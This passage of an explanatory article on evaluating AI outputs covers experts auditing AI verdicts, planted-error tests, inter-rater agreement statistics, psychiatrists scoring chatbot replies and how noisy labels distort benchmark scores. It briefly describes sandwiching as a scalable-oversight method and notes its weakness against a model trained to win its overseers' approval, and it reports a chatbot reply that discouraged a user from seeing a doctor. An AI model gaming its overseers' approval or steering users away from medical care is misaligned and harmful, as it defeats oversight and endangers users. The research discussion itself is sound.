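| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts did not simply defer to the AI. They would have had 104 correct answers if they had copied all its verdicts, but they ended with 115. They accepted 32 of the 40 challenges that were right and rejected 19 of the 23 that were wrong.

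But the experts rechecked only the claims the AI had disputed. They had been wrong about 40 of those 63 claims, compared with 16 of the other 80. So they could tell from the disputes alone where their mistakes were likely to be, before reading any of the AI's evidence. The study had no group that was told only which claims to recheck, and no group that rechecked claims without AI.

Some results suggest that the evidence mattered. The last audit, when the strongest verifier joined, took less than 6% of the experts' time but added about five points, though by then the experts also knew the claims and the literature better. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues used AI systems as the auditors, and a weaker system auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. They concluded that the available evidence limited the results more than the auditor's skill did. *Ground truth is a process,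 not a dataset*, Amazon's post about the study, gives a plausible reason: experts who start from scratch must find and interpret the evidence themselves, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases.

To separate these effects, researchers could give one group of experts more time, tell a second group which claims were in dispute, and show a third the AI's evidence as well. None of this would help with the 16 items that both the expert and the AI got wrong, because nobody rechecks an answer when the two agree.

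### Planted errors in an AI judge's ratings

In the EduPanel study, Dong and colleagues planted errors in the AI judge's verdicts. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten aspects of teaching, using a scale from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's scores and explanations and said how far they agreed with each. In 26 valid test cases, the researchers had moved the AI's score by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that the researchers had changed any of its scores.

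The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's sound ratings. Their catch rate rose from 29% when the score was off by two points to 55% when it was off by four. If one in ten of the AI's ratings were wrong, an expert's objection would raise the chance of a mistake from 10% to about 33%, but an expert's agreement would lower it only to about 6.5%. An organisation that has experts sign off on an AI judge's ratings would therefore get very little assurance from their approval.

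The 44% is more comparable to DeepFact's detection rate of 53% to 73% than to its 60.8%, which also counts correct verdicts on true claims. The teaching experts did worse, perhaps because a teaching score is less clear-cut than a factual claim. They had agreed with one another only moderately when working alone.

EduPanel also does not show how much of the experts' improvement came from rating the videos a second time. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's original ratings, but, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, no group rated the videos again without AI.

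Their test also left out errors that an expert could catch only with knowledge from outside the video. One video happened to contain a real error of this kind, placing DNA replication in the wrong stage of the cell cycle. The AI detected it, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they worked alone, and one said they didn't know the subject well enough to judge. The 44% therefore doesn't measure how often experts would catch the AI making such a mistake.

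### Errors that nobody knew how to plant

Every test of this kind has a similar gap, because it can include only errors that somebody knows how to make. The expert in the earlier example missed only 5% of familiar flaws but most of the unfamiliar ones. A test made only of familiar flaws would put the expert's false acceptance rate at 5%, both when the true rate was 20% and after training had raised it to 40%.

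Real errors have proved harder to catch than planted ones in at least two studies of automated checkers. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, examined software that answers questions from a database and withholds those answers in which it has little confidence. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, and the software withheld 70% to 100% of each kind. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers it had produced itself, and it also withheld 35.7% of the correct ones, so on real errors it did little better than withholding answers at random. The planted errors that were easiest to catch, such as a reference to a table that did not exist, were the ones its checks had been built to find.

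Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, found a similar drop with newspaper articles. They changed words and numbers in articles from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the mistakes. It scored 52.0% on F1, a measure that is high only when a system finds most of the wrong words and flags few right ones. On 147 real mistakes that Nikkei had printed and later corrected, it scored 16.9%. Editors had already missed those mistakes, so they are probably harder to find than the average mistake in a draft, but they are also the kind that a new check is supposed to find.

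Planted errors can look realistic and still differ from the errors people actually make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI models to write faulty programs in the style of students. Human raters took 84% of these programs for students' work and found the AI's errors more plausible than the real ones. But the AI mostly produced textbook mistakes, while more than a quarter of the real students' programs had errors that fitted none of the study's named categories.

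Testers also have to guess how common each kind of error is in real papers. Litvak threw out a first set of planted errors because the AI reviewers found them too easily, then spread the final 100 evenly over the categories. He considered estimating the real frequencies from the errors that reviewers find. If they catch 10% of some kind when it is planted, real papers should contain about ten times as many as the reviewers report. The method fails for a kind they never catch, because they would report none however many there were.

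### Sandwiching

Researchers can avoid made-up errors by using the mistakes that AI systems make by themselves, on questions that are too hard for the people being tested but not for experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, and called it "sandwiching" because the model is more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good answers from the model, or judges the answers it gives, using whatever tools the researchers want to try. The more capable group then supplies the answers for scoring. For medical advice, the two groups could be ordinary people and doctors. The doctors must take no part in the method itself, because it is supposed to work without experts.

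*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. People answered two sets of hard multiple-choice questions by talking with a language model, which worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well".

Sandwiching requires tasks on which a model falls between experts and a less capable group, and these become fewer as models overtake experts in more fields. A reader of Cotra's post suggested creating the less capable group artificially, by giving competent people too little time or only some of the facts. Another reader pointed out that people largely agree on what good medical advice is. Sandwiching is less useful where experts hold different standards, because researchers must first choose whose answers to score against.

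Sandwiching offers the best reply to the worry about unrecognised errors, because the people being tested face mistakes that no tester designed and that they can't recognise unaided. Experts will be in the same position when they judge a system that knows more than they do. Cotra argues that if the same tools work in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect the tools to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better.

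This argument is reasonable for small steps. Researchers can check part of it by testing whether a method that lets beginners match students also lets students match specialists. If the method works less well as the questions get harder, that is a reason not to trust it on even harder ones. The argument is much weaker for a model that is far ahead of everyone, or one that developers have trained to win the approval of the people using the method. It also can't rule out a mistake that the more capable group shares, because the answers used for scoring would contain it too.

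A low score on a test with planted errors is easier to interpret than a high one. If an evaluator misses half the errors that a tester could think of, there is little reason to trust them to catch subtler ones. A high score shows that the evaluator can catch the kinds of error that were planted. How well it predicts their performance on real work depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones.

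## Measuring how much experts disagree

Testers can plant an error only if people agree that it is one. People will agree that a swapped citation is an error, but they may not agree on whether a chatbot's reply to someone in distress contains one. For outputs like that reply, researchers usually ask several experts to rate the same items and measure reliability by how closely the ratings match. If reliability is low, they have to find out why before they can decide what to do about it.

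### Agreement and chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two experts give the same verdict. It can be high even when their verdicts are almost unrelated. Suppose two experts each pass 90% of a system's outputs and agree on 84% of them. If each passed 90% at random, they would both pass 81% of the outputs and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

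$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa is only 0.11 here because the experts rarely agree on which outputs should fail. Out of 100 outputs, both experts pass 82, both fail 2, and they split on 16. Each expert fails ten outputs, and the other fails only two of those.

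Kappa can mislead in the other direction. *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope technique for breast cancer surgery, reports 146 paired readings by two pathologists. They agreed on whether a specimen was suitable 98.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.651. They agreed on whether it contained a tumour 97.3% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.942. Those figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 96% on suitability and about 53% on tumours. Nearly every specimen was suitable, so two disagreements were enough to pull kappa down. When almost all the items are alike, a low kappa may only mean that the sample had too few exceptions to test the experts.

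*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which some disagreements are bigger than others:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings picked from the whole pool, regardless of item. For categories, the distance is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference. Alpha is negative when ratings of the same item are further apart on average than ratings picked at random. If one rater gives everything a 4 and another gives everything a 2, the ratings of every item differ by two points, but two ratings from the pool match about half the time, so alpha is close to −1.

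The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) divides the variation in numerical scores by its source:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The numerator is the variation due to differences between items. In the denominator, $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation due to some raters scoring higher overall than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ covers everything else, including a rater's reaction to a particular item and inattention. Some versions of the ICC leave out $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ and so ignore differences in how strict raters are.

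| Measure | Data it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Verdicts that either match or don't | High when nearly everything passes |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and a set of categories | Low when nearly all items are alike, even if the raters seldom differ |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters; categories, grades or scores; missing ratings | Negative when one rater is much stricter, even if all rank the items alike |
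| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores from two or more raters | Low when the items are all about equally good |

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) used the ICC and alpha to test whether psychiatrists agree about chatbot replies. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one drinker writes only that "my after-work routine has gotten a bit more... elaborate", while another says outright that the drinking has got much worse. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies.

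Three certified psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience scored all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each reply. Afterwards, each gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Average score from A, B and C |
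|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28, 3.78, 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42, 3.76, 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20, 3.73, 3.51 |
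| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |

An ICC below 0.40 is commonly considered poor, and an alpha below 0.67 is considered too low to support conclusions. Every factor falls below both thresholds. This may be partly because the replies varied little in quality, since capable models wrote all of them and the average score was about 3.9 out of 5.

Expert A's average for boundaries was 1.69 points above Expert C's, and alpha heavily penalises a steady gap like that, as it did with the raters who always gave 4 and 2. Alpha can therefore be negative even though the experts did not rank the replies in opposite orders. If they had, the ICC would not be positive.

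The experts disagreed more on some subjects than on others. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for a reply lay, on average, from their mean. The figure was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only about 0.14 points, so the experts were not in close agreement even on the subjects where they disagreed less.

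### What the interviews found

Expert A put safety first and generally passed replies that could not hurt anyone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and pointed out that a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. Expert C stressed culture and circumstances. C thought replies should state plainly that they come from an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot lacks information about how isolated its user is or whom the user can turn to.

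C gave a high score for boundaries only to replies that did this, and hardly any did, so C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%). A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A scored 4, but that is hardly more than the 92% for all replies. A rater who almost never changes score can't agree with anyone about which replies are better. The lowest ICC in the study therefore depends a good deal on C's rule.

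The wording of the scale also added to the disagreement. It defined a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as clearly stating the chatbot's role and recommending professional care. A reply that has no disclaimer but recommends a doctor and does not overstep partly fits both scores. If the researchers had asked separately whether each reply contained a disclaimer and whether it recommended care, the experts would probably have agreed on nearly all the answers. A and C would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but their disagreement would have been explicit.

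The paper's account of Expert C also conflicts with its rating scales. It presents C as the strictest rater throughout, who saw the replies as more harmful than the other experts did, and cites C's high scores on the two harm factors. But a 5 on those scales means "no foreseeable harm", so C's scores, read as written, make C the expert who found the replies least harmful. Either the paper misreads the scores or C mistakenly used the scale backwards. The interviews still show a real dispute about disclaimers, but they don't show that one coherent clinical philosophy explains all of C's scores.

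### What averaging does

The usual response to disagreement is to average the scores. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, $R_k$, from the reliability of one, $R_1$:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

It assumes that the extra raters resemble the original ones and make their errors independently. When Jafari and colleagues pooled all eight factors, the ICC for a single rater was 0.269.

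| Number of raters | All factors pooled | Boundaries only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The pooled figure is probably a little too high, since it exceeds the figures for six of the eight factors. If harm scores are generally high and boundary scores generally low, for example, pooling counts that difference as agreement among the raters. Starting from 0.21, the average of the eight separate ICCs, ten raters would reach about 0.72.

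Adding experts makes their average score more reliable. Ten psychiatrists would produce a much more stable average than three, and a second panel of ten would give similar scores. Jafari is therefore wrong about reliability when saying, in Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, "It doesn't matter how many experts you have – 3, 10, or 1,000".

But the average estimates what psychiatrists think as a whole, and possibly none of them holds that view. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share A's rule and half share C's, and a reply recommends professional help without mentioning that it comes from an AI. Half would rate it 4 and half would rate it 2, so the average of a thousand ratings will be very close to 3. In the study's rubric, a 3 describes a reply that is slightly too directive and has a partial disclaimer, which is not how either group judged this one.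 A model trained on these averages would learn a standard that none of the psychiatrists had chosen.

Jafari's point is therefore a sound objection to averaging, but not a reason to stop at three experts. The researchers advise developers to preserve disagreement, and that takes more people. With three raters, nobody can tell whether a third of psychiatrists share C's view or only one in fifty. A thousand ratings would show one cluster at 2, another at 4, and the size of each. The Stanford article also mentions a poll of more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This suggests the three in the study were not unusual, though a single poll can't show whether each person would answer the same way a week later.

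### Finding the source of disagreement

Averaging expert ratings is appropriate when the experts share a standard and apply it with random errors, but not when they hold different standards. Neither the ICC nor alpha distinguishes these cases, and an overall figure doesn't show which items lowered agreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three sets of human ratings and found that the share of items with low consensus ranged from 3% to 50%.

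Researchers can learn more by having experts rate some items twice, comparing the raters' averages, and talking to the experts.

| Source of disagreement | The same expert rates the item again | Raters' averages | What the experts say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Scores change | Similar | One of them missed something |
| Leniency | Scores hold | One is higher across the board | They see the same faults but deduct different amounts |
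| Different standards | Scores hold | May match overall but differ on some factors | Each understands the other's reason and still disagrees |
| Missing information | Scores may change as the expert imagines a different case | Similar | They assumed different facts, and agree once they have the real ones |

*Repeat ratings* show the most agreement to expect between experts. If each expert's first and second ratings correlate at only 0.3, the ratings of two experts with identical standards will also correlate at about 0.3. If the psychiatrists were that inconsistent, inconsistency alone could explain almost all their disagreement, but if their repeat ratings correlated at 0.9, most of it would have to come from lasting differences between them. Jafari and colleagues had each expert rate each reply only once, so they can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth, and they list this as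 a limitation.

Experts in other fields are fairly inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-examined biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnoses 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for benign tissue with abnormal cells. Researchers can test for this with little extra work by hiding a few duplicates in the workload, far enough apart that the experts don't remember them.

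An expert's average score shows how lenient that expert is. If the disagreement mostly disappears once researchers subtract each expert's average from that expert's scores, the experts mainly differed in how strictly they applied the same standard. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tested for this in 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI replies to medical questions met particular criteria. Differences in leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation. Another 15.8% came from the criteria, some of which were easier to meet, and the remaining 81.8% came from how individual physicians judged individual cases. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement.

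The physicians disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine was uncertain. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Perhaps they agreed that a good reply to a medically uncertain question should admit what doctors don't know. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell how much of the rest was due to carelessness.

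Missing information probably affected the psychiatrists too. Expert B said of picturing the user behind a message, "I might imagine a different person than you do". Jafari and colleagues are right that no change to the rubric could remove this limit, but they could have changed the messages. Adding the user's age and living situation to some messages would have shown whether the scores moved closer together.

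*Discussion* helps to show whether experts disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they have different standards. An expert who says "I hadn't noticed that" has made a mistake, while one who says "I noticed, and I don't think it matters" has a different standard. Jafari and colleagues worry that long discussion would produce conformity, and they are right if the panel has to reach a single verdict. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by letting the experts hear one another's reasons and then rate the items again in private.

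*Interviews* can mislead, because people may explain a score with a rule they thought of later. In the psychiatric study, the interviews came after the ratings, and the researchers analysed them to explain disagreements they had already found. A standard is more convincing if the expert states it before scoring and it then predicts the scores.

### Business proposals

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried something close to this with nine experts who had scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They adjusted a small language model to predict each expert's scores, first using the expert's professional background and then adding the criteria the expert claimed to follow. Adding the criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 percentage points.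 The model was a poor predictor to begin with, right between 20% and 39% of the time, so it may have used the criteria badly. The experts had also written down their criteria after scoring the proposals.

Some of the experts scored proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of those scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores this covers, and it could be as few as eight. Still, one point is a large change on a scale with four or five levels, so some of the disagreement between these experts came from individual experts scoring inconsistently.

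*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) also found evidence of lasting differences between experts. On proposals about language technology, alpha ranged from −0.23 for whether customers needed the product to 0.48 for market size. The researchers then gave an AI judge some of one expert's past scores. For most qualities, it predicted that expert's scores better than a judge that had seen other experts' scores. Past scores would not help predict purely careless scoring, so the experts must have had some stable habits. Those habits may just have been differences in leniency, though, because a judge can predict better simply by learning that one expert scores generously.

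Hirota and colleagues also report that the experts agreed more about which proposals were above average than about exact scores. They measured the overlap between two experts' lists of above-average proposals by dividing the number of proposals on both lists by the number on either. Two people who each picked half the proposals at random would score about 0.33, so some of the reported figures, such as 0.42, show not much more agreement than chance would produce.

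### When experts agree and are wrong

Experts can agree well even when judging how chatbots respond to suicidal users. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* by Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), six clinicians used a form with 30 concrete items to judge 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were suicidal. Their alpha was 0.77. Still, the three clinicians assigned to each conversation were not unanimous on about a quarter of the verdicts, and when two of them differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

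The specific questions on the form probably helped the clinicians agree. But all six worked for the same company, Spring Health, and received feedback during the study, so clinicians trained elsewhere might agree less.

More specific instructions can also raise agreement without improving the judgements, as the imagined list of derogatory words would. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an AI model rewrite the parts of a scoring guide on which five AI judges disagreed most. When the judges used the new guide to score news summaries, alpha between them rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), AI evaluators that each wrote their own scoring guide agreed only weakly, with average correlations of 0.22 and 0.25. Giving them a shared list of headings, with nothing under them, more than doubled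 those correlations.

Evaluators may also agree because they share a bias. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared two AI judges with human experts on literature reviews written by AI. The judges' agreement with each other stayed above 0.7 on every quality, even where they agreed poorly with the experts. The researchers suspect that both judges favoured fluent, well-formatted text over reviews whose claims were supported by the papers they cited.

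Human experts can make the same kind of mistake, as when all twelve teaching experts accepted the error about DNA replication. In *GrowLoop* by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), three experts rated 712 chatbot replies as fatal, poor or good according to how human they seemed. All three gave the same rating to only 51.1% of the replies. In one reply, the chatbot offered a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. An AI judge flagged it, but none of the three experts rated it as fatal.

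## How disagreement changes the score an AI system receives

If testers used those three experts' ratings as reference labels, the AI judge would lose a point for flagging that reply. One lost point hardly matters, but on a hard task a large share of the labels may be wrong. The scores can then understate the difference between two systems or rank the worse one first.

### Wrong labels

Take a benchmark made up of yes-or-no items. Let $a$ be a system's true accuracy, meaning the share of items it answers correctly, and let $e$ be the share of reference labels that are wrong. The system earns a point when it and the label are both right. It also earns one when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers they must then match. If the system's mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes, its score is

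$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

When a fifth of the labels are wrong, a system whose true accuracy is 95% scores 77%, and one whose true accuracy is 85% scores 71%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to six. If both systems answer the same items, testers need roughly three times as many items to be as sure which system is better as they would be with correct labels.

Testers who know $e$ can recover the system's accuracy by subtracting $e$ from the score and dividing by $1-2e$, which turns 77% back into 95%. But a small error in $e$ makes a large difference. Testers who believe that 15% of the labels are wrong, when the real figure is 20%, will estimate the same system's accuracy at 89%.

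Independence is often a bad assumption too. A model that learned from people's labels has probably picked up some of their mistakes, and fluent writing can mislead both people and models. In the extreme case, a system repeats every mistake in the labels. If 80% of the labels are correct, that system is 80% accurate but scores 100%, while a perfect system scores 80%.

In general, if $b$ is the share of items on which the system and the label are both wrong, the score is $a - e + 2b$. The table uses the same two systems, and a fifth of the labels are still wrong.

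| Where the system's mistakes fall | True accuracy 95% | True accuracy 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Never on wrongly labelled items | 75% | 65% |
| Independently of the labels' mistakes | 77% | 71% |
| Only on wrongly labelled items | 85% | 95% |

The less accurate system can therefore outscore the more accurate one by as much as 20 points. If testers have good reason to think that a fifth of their labels are wrong, they should be suspicious of any score well above 80%, because a system can reach such a score only by matching some of the wrong labels.

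### Scoring against experts who disagree

When experts disagree, a label may depend on which expert supplied it. Suppose testers score each item against one randomly chosen expert, and 70% of experts share the majority view on every item. A system that gives the majority answer will match the chosen expert 70% of the time, and one that gives the minority answer will match 30%. So no system can average above 70%.

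An expert who gives the majority answer 70% of the time will match another such expert on 58% of items, since both give the majority answer on 49% and both give the minority answer on 9%. A system that has learned to predict the majority answer will match an expert on 70% of items. It therefore beats the typical expert by 12 points, even if it has no information that the experts lack.

This may help explain some reports that AI systems outperform people. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examines the rating of classroom teaching, a task on which human experts were very unreliable. One family of models achieved "super-human" results on the standard measures, but methods that accounted for the unreliable labels showed that these models relied on spurious correlations, and that both the models and the human raters had racial biases.

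A larger panel raises the highest score a system can reach on average. If 70% of experts share the majority view on each item and testers use a panel's majority vote as the label, a system that always gives the profession's majority view will match a panel of three on 78% of items, a panel of five on 84% and a panel of eleven on 92%. It misses the rest because a small panel's majority sometimes differs from the profession's.

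### Experts and coin tosses

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the accuracy to expect from an expert when testers score that expert against other experts' majority vote. If a share $p_d$ of experts choose the majority answer, another expert with the same training should also choose it with probability $p_d$, so that expert's expected accuracy is $p_d$.

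When 90% of experts agree on each of 100 yes-or-no items, an expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80. When only 60% agree, that chance falls to about one in 60,000, and the expert scores 60 on average, compared with 50 for someone who answers by tossing a coin. When experts split evenly, both average 50.

Some measures look even worse when a condition is rare. Suppose the majority finds a disease in 10 of 1,000 scans, and an expert agrees with the majority on 90% of the diseased scans and 90% of the healthy ones. The expert flags 9 of the 10 diseased scans and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only about 8% of the flagged scans show the disease. Real specialists probably raise fewer false alarms, but testers still need to know how common a condition is before they interpret such a figure.

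The researchers compared their prediction with real readings of 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the labels, and three others read the same images. When all five agreed, the other three matched the label 95% of the time on average. When the five split three to two, the other three matched it 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%.

Elangovan and colleagues also gave the X-rays to four AI models. The table shows the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.0 and the average accuracy of the three extra radiologists on two tasks.

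| Task and reader | Panel unanimous | Split 4–1 | Split 3–2 | All 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices: radiologists | 98% | 90% | 67% | 93% |
| Medical devices: Gemini 3.0 | 72% | 77% | 62% | 72% |
| Enlarged heart: radiologists | 98% | 79% | 66% | 81% |
| Enlarged heart: Gemini 3.0 | 91% | 72% | 63% | 75% |

On medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model was 26 points behind when the panel was unanimous but only 5 points behind when it was most divided, so most of its weakness did not show on the most contested images. The overall score still showed a gap of 21 points because the panel was unanimous on 345 of the 500 images. An overall score is badly misleading only when contested items make up much of the test.

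The paper's most striking example is the detection of an enlarged heart, scored by F1, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The radiologists led Gemini by 2 points overall and by 35 points on images where the panel was unanimous. However, only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so a few images could have produced most of the 35-point gap. In accuracy, Gemini trailed by 6 points overall and by 7 points on unanimous images.

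A second test, on about 200,000 mammograms, is weaker evidence because the researchers had no additional doctor to score. Instead, they scored an answer drawn at random from those that had produced the labels. Where the doctors had agreed, this answer was bound to match the label.

The coin model describes a typical expert well, but Elangovan and colleagues go too far when they apply it to every classifier. They mention an earlier study in which models scored 67% on contested items where people scored 57%, and suggest that chance could explain a difference of that size. But the models may have learned to predict the majority answer, and a classifier that can do that will score above $p_d$ when testers score against the majority.

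The researchers recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, and they warn against drawing conclusions from an overall score below 80% on yes-or-no items. The 80% threshold is crude, because both systems in the first example above scored below it, yet a test with enough items would show which was better. Separating the results by agreement is more useful, provided each item has enough ratings. If the profession is evenly divided on an item, three raters will still all agree a quarter of the time by chance, and five will about 6% of the time. Unanimous items also tend to be the easy ones, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well a system handles hard cases.

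### How this flatters AI judges

Testers often decide whether to trust an AI judge by checking how well it agrees with people, and contested items can distort this check in the same way. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined a dataset in which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Across the whole dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 between the people and 0.72 between the human majority and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model seemed to agree with people as well as they agreed with one another.

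On the items that divided people most, alpha was 0.04 between the people and 0.37 between the majority and the model. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the figures were 1.00 and 0.83. The 1.00 is true by definition because the researchers selected those items for perfect agreement. The comparison also favours the model because it uses the human majority and the model's most common answer over 20 runs, and majority answers vary less than individual ones. Claude gave a different answer on 11% of the items where all five people agreed, a more useful result that testers would have missed if they had looked only at the overall alpha.

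The result also depends on which people the testers choose. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The same AI judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Larger versions of the judge agreed better with the experts but no better with the crowdworkers.

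One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended mainly on which news article the summary described and hardly at all on which system had written it, so they were of little use for comparing systems, even though both panels looked sound on reliability statistics. The experts had the advantage of seeing one another's scores before a second round of rating. As Narayanan acknowledges, the study shows that the two panels are not interchangeable, but not that either is right.

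### Four ways to use several ratings

Once testers have several ratings of an item, they must decide what to compare the system with. Suppose ten experts rate a reply from 1 to 5, and six give it a 4 and four give it a 2.

| Method | Reference for this reply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 | The four experts who gave a 2 |
| Averaging | 3.2 | That nobody gave a 3 |
| Keeping the whole distribution | 60% gave a 4, 40% gave a 2 | Whether those who gave a 4 would have accepted a 3 |
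| Marking every acceptable rating | Perhaps 70% accept a 3, 60% a 4 and 40% a 2 | Which acceptable rating each expert prefers |

Majority vote suits questions that have one right answer, which most experts get right. It gives the same result whether the experts split six to four or agree ten to nothing.

*Averaging* experts' ratings can produce a score that no expert would give, as with the psychiatrists. Testers can also average the possible ratings from a single AI judge. A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating, and testers usually take only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging all the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, consistently worked better. One likely reason is that an average can distinguish a 4 that was by far the most likely rating from a 4 that was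 only slightly more likely than a 3.

*Keeping the distribution* means comparing the system's spread of answers with the experts'. One measure, total variation, adds up the differences between the two at each score. For the reply above, a judge that gives a 4 every time has a total variation of 0.8, because it is 40 percentage points too high on 4 and 40 too low on 2. A judge that gives a 4 on 60% of its runs and a 2 on the rest has a perfect total variation of 0, although both judges would be right by majority vote.

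Individual experts can also be unsure, and dermatologists often record this by listing several possible diagnoses. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Webster and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual tests ignore both this uncertainty and the disagreement between dermatologists.

Elangovan and colleagues doubt that keeping the distribution of expert answers solves the problem, because an expert's answers can still be indistinguishable from random ones. They are right about items that split experts evenly, since random answers match that distribution. But when experts split 70–30, random answers measurably differ from the distribution, so a system that reproduces the split can be distinguished from one that guesses at random.

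*Marking every acceptable answer* takes raters more work but records information that the other methods lose. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proves that testers generally can't reconstruct these fuller responses from *forced choice*, in which each rater has to pick one answer.

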